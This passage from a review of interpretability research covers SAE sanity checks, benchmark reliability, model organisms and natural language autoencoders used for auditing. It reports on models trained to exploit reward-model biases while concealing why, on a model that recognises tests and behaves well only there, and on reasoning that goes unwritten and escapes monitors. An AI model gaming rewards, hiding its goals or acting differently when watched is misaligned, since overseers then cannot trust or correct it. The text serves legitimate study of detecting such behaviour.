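Their best-known argument uses the toy network. They take the direction of the third value, which everyone agrees is faithful, and remove the part that doesn't affect the output, leaving $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that patching along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction would also count as an illusion under the test.

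That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. However, the misleading direction leaves the same remainder after rescaling, so it also gives 5. The toy network therefore can't show that removing the disconnected part separates faithful directions from misleading ones, and the argument about GPT-2 depends more on the whole-layer patch and the random weights.

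Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that a model whose confidence in the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost about half its score gap without changing its behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that half the gap is a lot for one component, because three such components together would reliably change the answer. In the experiments on facts, DAS was trained on a single pair at a time, so the directions it found may not work for any other pair. This is a fair criticism of how DAS was used there, but it doesn't explain the result with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

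Like Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found the name signal in the residual stream when they repeated the search. Patching there gave the intended answer 70% of the time, and they found almost no signal in the MLP layer. The two groups disagree about how to describe a direction that has an effect only when someone patches it. It could belong to a pair of real signals that normally cancel, like the units that add and subtract $x$. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their argument implies that such directions exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. They concede that it's hard to define the true explanation. Even in the toy network, where every weight is known, rotating the axes makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one.

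### Planted features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder without training a language model at all. They invent a set of features, mix them into artificial activations, and check whether the SAE finds them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation is

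$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $f_i$ is a feature's direction, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features are active at once. The researchers gave each SAE a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries, so it had the right settings from the start.

They scored reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average. They scored recovery of each planted feature by its best match among the SAE's dictionary entries $d_j$:

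$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

A score of 1 means that some entry points in exactly the same direction.

The tests covered four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE). TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for every input. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the earliest entries must produce a usable copy of the input on their own.

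In the easier setting, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained between 67% and 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a recovery score above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers suggest that TopK's fixed limit on how many latents can be active for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

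In the harder setting, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in real models. Each of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A rare feature adds so little to the total error that an SAE can leave it out and still reconstruct the activations well.

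The features in this test were independent of one another, unlike those in a language model. The result still shows that good reconstruction doesn't imply recovery, because one counterexample is enough. It's much weaker evidence that TopK is the best type to use on a real model.

### Random baselines on real models

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while limiting how much parts of them could learn. One baseline froze the dictionary directions at random values. Another froze the encoder, which decides when each dictionary entry is active. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each dictionary direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

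These results are for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma. Probing accuracy is how accurately a single dictionary entry classifies texts, with 0.5 as chance. Editing measures whether changing entries alters one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
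| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a further test, one language model described what activates an entry and another used the description to predict where the entry would be active. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline comes close on every measure, and the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure. Over three training runs per SAE, the fully trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a real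 feature, far above chance in 2,304 dimensions.

The fully frozen baselines are harder to dismiss, because an SAE with entirely random directions scored within 0.03 of the trained one on probing. Among more than 70,000 entries, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A probing score of 0.69 is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, and researchers need to report the frozen score next to it. TopK showed the same pattern on Gemma, so its success with planted features did not carry over to that model.

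### Harder planted features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the artificial data more like what researchers expect inside a language model. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the 16,384 form trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 entries, because they expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has room for.

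The recovery score pairs each SAE entry with a different planted feature and averages the similarity of the pairs, so no feature is counted twice. Matryoshka SAEs did best on this score and on detecting when a feature was active, although their reconstructions were poor. But their detection score (F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms) peaked at about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97.

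The Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks dictionary entries one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the known features poorly. Someone choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would have picked it. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions so that they overlapped more, its reconstructions improved while its recovery got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct the activations.

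The ranking of SAE types is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same artificial data and found TopK best and Matryoshka worst. But they used their own training settings and a score that lets several features share an entry, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK. Until someone tests all the types under the same conditions, neither ranking is a good reason to prefer one type over another.

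### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Researchers usually compare SAEs on real models with a suite called SAEBench, whose scores stand in for the unknown true quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the 16,384 planted features to check three of those scores:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few SAE entries to detect a concept.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the entries most relevant to one class, such as a profession, and checks that a probe for that class suffers more than probes for related classes.
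- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, for instance one trained on data in which all doctors are male. It then deletes the entries linked to the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin built artificial versions of these tasks and ran them on 35 SAEs of varying quality. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark score and the true recovery score, which should be close to 1 for a good benchmark. It should be close to 0 for the negative controls, because they use rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn. The three columns show results for 1, 4 and 16 entries in the probing tasks, and for 10, 100 and 500 deleted entries in the others.

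| Benchmark | Few entries | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single features, negative control | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, negative control | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked true recovery reasonably well. TPP scores were unrelated to it at the usual setting of 10 entries, and at every setting they tracked quality better on features the SAEs had no room for than on those they could learn. SCR looked acceptable at 10 entries, but at 500 it tended to give better SAEs lower scores. Chanin also included a perfect SAE, built directly from the planted features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even at 10 entries.

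The failures also appeared on a real model. During training on Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs' TPP and SCR scores with 500 deleted entries fell, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark.

Sparse probing with 16 entries detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, even though their true recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This helps explain how probing can rank trained SAEs fairly well and still give a high score to one with random directions. On Gemma, the most reliable benchmark was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even that separated similar SAEs poorly.

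Chanin could not check the automated descriptions or the editing test this way, because planted features have no meaning in ordinary language and there is no language model to edit. On Gemma, the soft-frozen baseline came closest to the fully trained SAE on these two measures.

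## Does a result on a planted answer carry over to ordinary models?

A researcher who wants a test model that is both realistic and fully understood usually has to give up one of the two. If she trains it the way companies train theirs, she can't be sure it learned the algorithm she expected. For example, Geiger and colleagues' adding network always gave the right total, but an observer could find a partial sum inside it that played no part in the answer. If she forces the model to follow a chosen algorithm, she knows how it works, but the training method or the algorithm may be unlike those of ordinary models.

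Better test models can reduce this problem by replacing a long list of doubts about a method with the single question of how realistic the test model is, which researchers can work on. The networks that Gupta and colleagues trained for InterpBench are a step in this direction. Even so, a score on such a benchmark deserves less trust than a score on a programming benchmark, where the test is close to the work people want done. A method could rank higher because it suits the unusual way those networks were trained. Researchers who use these tests still need to include baselines and controls and rule out other explanations.

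The few direct comparisons between planted and ordinary cases have given mixed results. The two SAE benchmarks that Chanin rejected failed on both planted features and Gemma 2 2B, but TopK SAEs had an advantage on planted features that they didn't have on Gemma.

### From toy models to model organisms

Nanda now prefers language models with a known property, called *model organisms*, to toy models. He wants them for tasks like testing a lie detector, which nobody can do without some known lies.

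A model organism is an ordinary language model with some extra training, so it avoids much of the artificiality of a compiled network. However, the researcher knows only which goal, secret or false fact she trained into the model, not which attention heads carry it. She can therefore score a claim that the model is hiding a certain goal, but not a claim about the circuit responsible.

In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues set out a broader version of this view in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Disappointed by attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, they now ask researchers to measure progress with *proxy tasks*, which are objective tasks on today's models that track a goal nobody can test directly yet. One example is finding the hidden goal of a model organism, and another is predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They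 suggest asking whether success on a proxy task would make you believe you had got closer to the goal it tracks.

The advice comes partly from the team's experience with SAEs, which it studied for much of 2024. It judged them by how well they reconstructed activations with few active entries, and Nanda says in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more once it tried using SAEs for specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on SAE entries would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but probes and other simple methods beat them at detecting or changing a concept the researchers could already name. Ordinary probes also beat SAEs at detecting planted features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments,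 so the artificial and real tests gave the same result on this point.

Researchers can also overfit to proxy tasks, so a good result on one may not carry over to realistic cases. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such confessions but miss real strategic deception. The team recommends regularly asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal, and trying the method on different data.

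Some proxy tasks use behaviour that nobody planted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. This kind of task is more realistic than a model organism, but the answer is less certain because the subtraction might have made the model behave worse for an unrelated reason. Nanda's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

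Researchers can doubt that toy models teach us much about language models and still use them to catch a broken method. A toy model has to work like a language model if we want to learn about language models from it, but to test a method on it, we need only a method that is supposed to work there. How Makelov and colleagues' three-value network turns $x$ into $x$ is of little interest in itself, but the network was enough to show that patching can have an effect through a direction the network doesn't use. They had to look in GPT-2 to find out whether this happens in practice.

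### A hidden goal to find

Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model organism by fine-tuning a language model to have a hidden goal. Other researchers, who did not know the goal, then tried to discover it. Keeping the goal from them matters because someone who knows the answer can easily see signs of it in ambiguous results.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its planted goal is to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. The developers first trained the model on texts that included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These range from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes that contain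 chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 while concealing why.

The other five preferences make the planted answer more convincing, because we would expect them in a model that pursues high scores but not in one that had merely picked up 47 habits.

Bricken and colleagues later gave the audit to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with an SAE whose training data lacked the documents about the invented paper. The SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating text. This comparison would have been impossible on an ordinary model, because nobody would have known which documents to leave out.

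### When the answer is too easy to find

A method can also succeed on a model organism because the extra training left traces that ordinary training does not leave. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice and had become more broadly misaligned, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

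The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words):

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

where $h^{\text{ft}}_j$ and $h^{\text{base}}_j$ are the fine-tuned and original models' activations at token $j$, and $N$ is the number of texts. They then used an existing technique to turn this difference into a list of related words. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about cat coffee. The texts that produced the difference had nothing to do with cats.

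Minder and colleagues measured how much this reveals by asking a GPT-5 agent to work out what each model had been trained for. Another model, which was given the answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right topic, and higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
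| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that had sent the model no prompts did far better than one that had sent it 50. The traces were still readable when the researchers compared the model with a version from before its chat training, even though that difference also included everything the chat training had changed. Chat training left little or no readable trace of its own, so a tool that uses such traces to find planted goals might find nothing in a model whose goal arose during broad, ordinary training.

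Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they patched the fine-tuned model so that its activations along the difference took the original model's values:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h^{\text{ft}} + \frac{\bar{\delta} \cdot (h^{\text{base}} - h^{\text{ft}})}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}\,\bar{\delta}$$

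The patch made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting unrelated text, as one would expect if the trace were a form of overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse on unrelated text, but comparable patches along other directions also made it worse.

Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. One unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2. However, models sometimes learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted property, but they can't rule out other artefacts. Their 33 models did not include the one from the auditing game. Its developers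 mixed the documents about the Oxford paper into a larger collection, which may make it a fairer test.

### When nobody is sure of the label

Mixing in other data doesn't help a researcher who is unsure what the right answer is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that people who build deception detectors have this problem. The detectors are meant to catch strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires clearly deceptive and clearly honest examples, which they think the field lacks.

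One difficulty is telling whether a model misleads people strategically or by reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, reflex is the more likely explanation. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.

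Roleplay can also be scored as dishonesty. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. MASK would count this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

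A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. In contrast, it almost always dropped its MASK characters when asked to stop roleplaying. If Gemini believed the prompt, it was mistaken rather than lying when it called itself Qwen.

Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a benchmark labels 50 transcripts as deceptive, but 40 are roleplay and 10 are strategic deception. A perfect detector of strategic deception flags those 10 and gets credit for catching 20% of the lies, while a detector that responds to fiction flags the other 40 and gets credit for 80%.

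Smith and colleagues had hoped that model organisms would solve this problem, but came to think that fine-tuning mostly doesn't. Training a model to say false things shapes its actions, and may only add a reflex. Researchers can instead train it on documents that treat a false claim as true, but this doesn't always implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. To find out whether it worked, they have to question the model as they would any other, and questioning stops working if they also train the model to hide the belief. They can get around this by planting beliefs that affect behaviour. For instance, they can train a model to believe that the user is a woman and to deny having any view, while its other answers still show the belief.

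Labels taken from a model's written reasoning are more reliable for now, because current models usually write out a complicated deception before attempting it. But this approach labels any deception the model doesn't write out as honest. It also can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of sentences about deception, and Nanda's team warned about the latter.

Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but they argue that nobody could currently show that it did. Their argument is weaker when the planted answer doesn't depend on a model's intentions. The guessing-game models, for example, have a secret word, such as "leaf", regardless of what they believe about the other player.

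### Tools that translate activations into text

The newest tools describe activations in ordinary sentences, which makes them easy to read and hard to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, uses two copies of a language model. One receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

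$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. Anthropic explains that it can't check directly whether a description is accurate, so it treats a good reconstruction as the sign of a good description. SAEs trained on planted features showed how badly that assumption can fail.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the NLA on the Haiku model with the planted goal. They trained the NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the documents about the Oxford paper. They chose an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because Sonnet 4.6 did not know about the original auditing game. The auditor succeeded if it established that the Haiku model knew its odd behaviours exploited the known biases of reward models.

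Agents with the NLA could succeed without access to the training data, which earlier successes had depended on. In a typical case, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that linked it to known reward-model biases. The SAE had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the behaviours, and it did not reliably help. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search the training data from both stages. These agents mostly searched the second stage, so they tended to miss the Oxford paper. The NLA gave no benefit to agents that could search only the first-stage documents, because they found the paper almost immediately by searching for "reward model". It also did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

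This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal something a model has learned but doesn't say. But the researchers used some knowledge of the answer to set up the test. They read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The planted goal may also have been unusually easy to read, since the descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study even when the prompt was a generic question about hidden goals. A useful follow-up would check whether this is the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues found.

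NLA outputs also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one output included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False claims about the input were common, and training did not make them rarer. Claims were right more often when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Readers can check claims about the input against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking in this way, and the same signs of reliability may not apply to those claims.

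Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether an ordinary model, Claude Opus 4.6, privately suspected that it was being tested. They didn't know the right answer, but they could predict how the result should change between situations. The NLA should report more suspicion in tests than in real use, less in tests rewritten to look more natural, and more or less when researchers push the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. The results generally moved as expected, although some of the differences from rewriting were within the noise. On seven of the 16 tests, the NLA detected suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts although the model never voiced any. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, however, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. The method can compare situations, but it doesn't measure how strongly the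 model suspects a test.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found examples that matched. Because this successful prediction was about an ordinary model, it avoids the worry about artificial training. But it is a single case, and the researchers chose which cases to report.

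Anthropic has already used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by other methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is increasingly concerned that reading a model's written reasoning will become a less dependable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.
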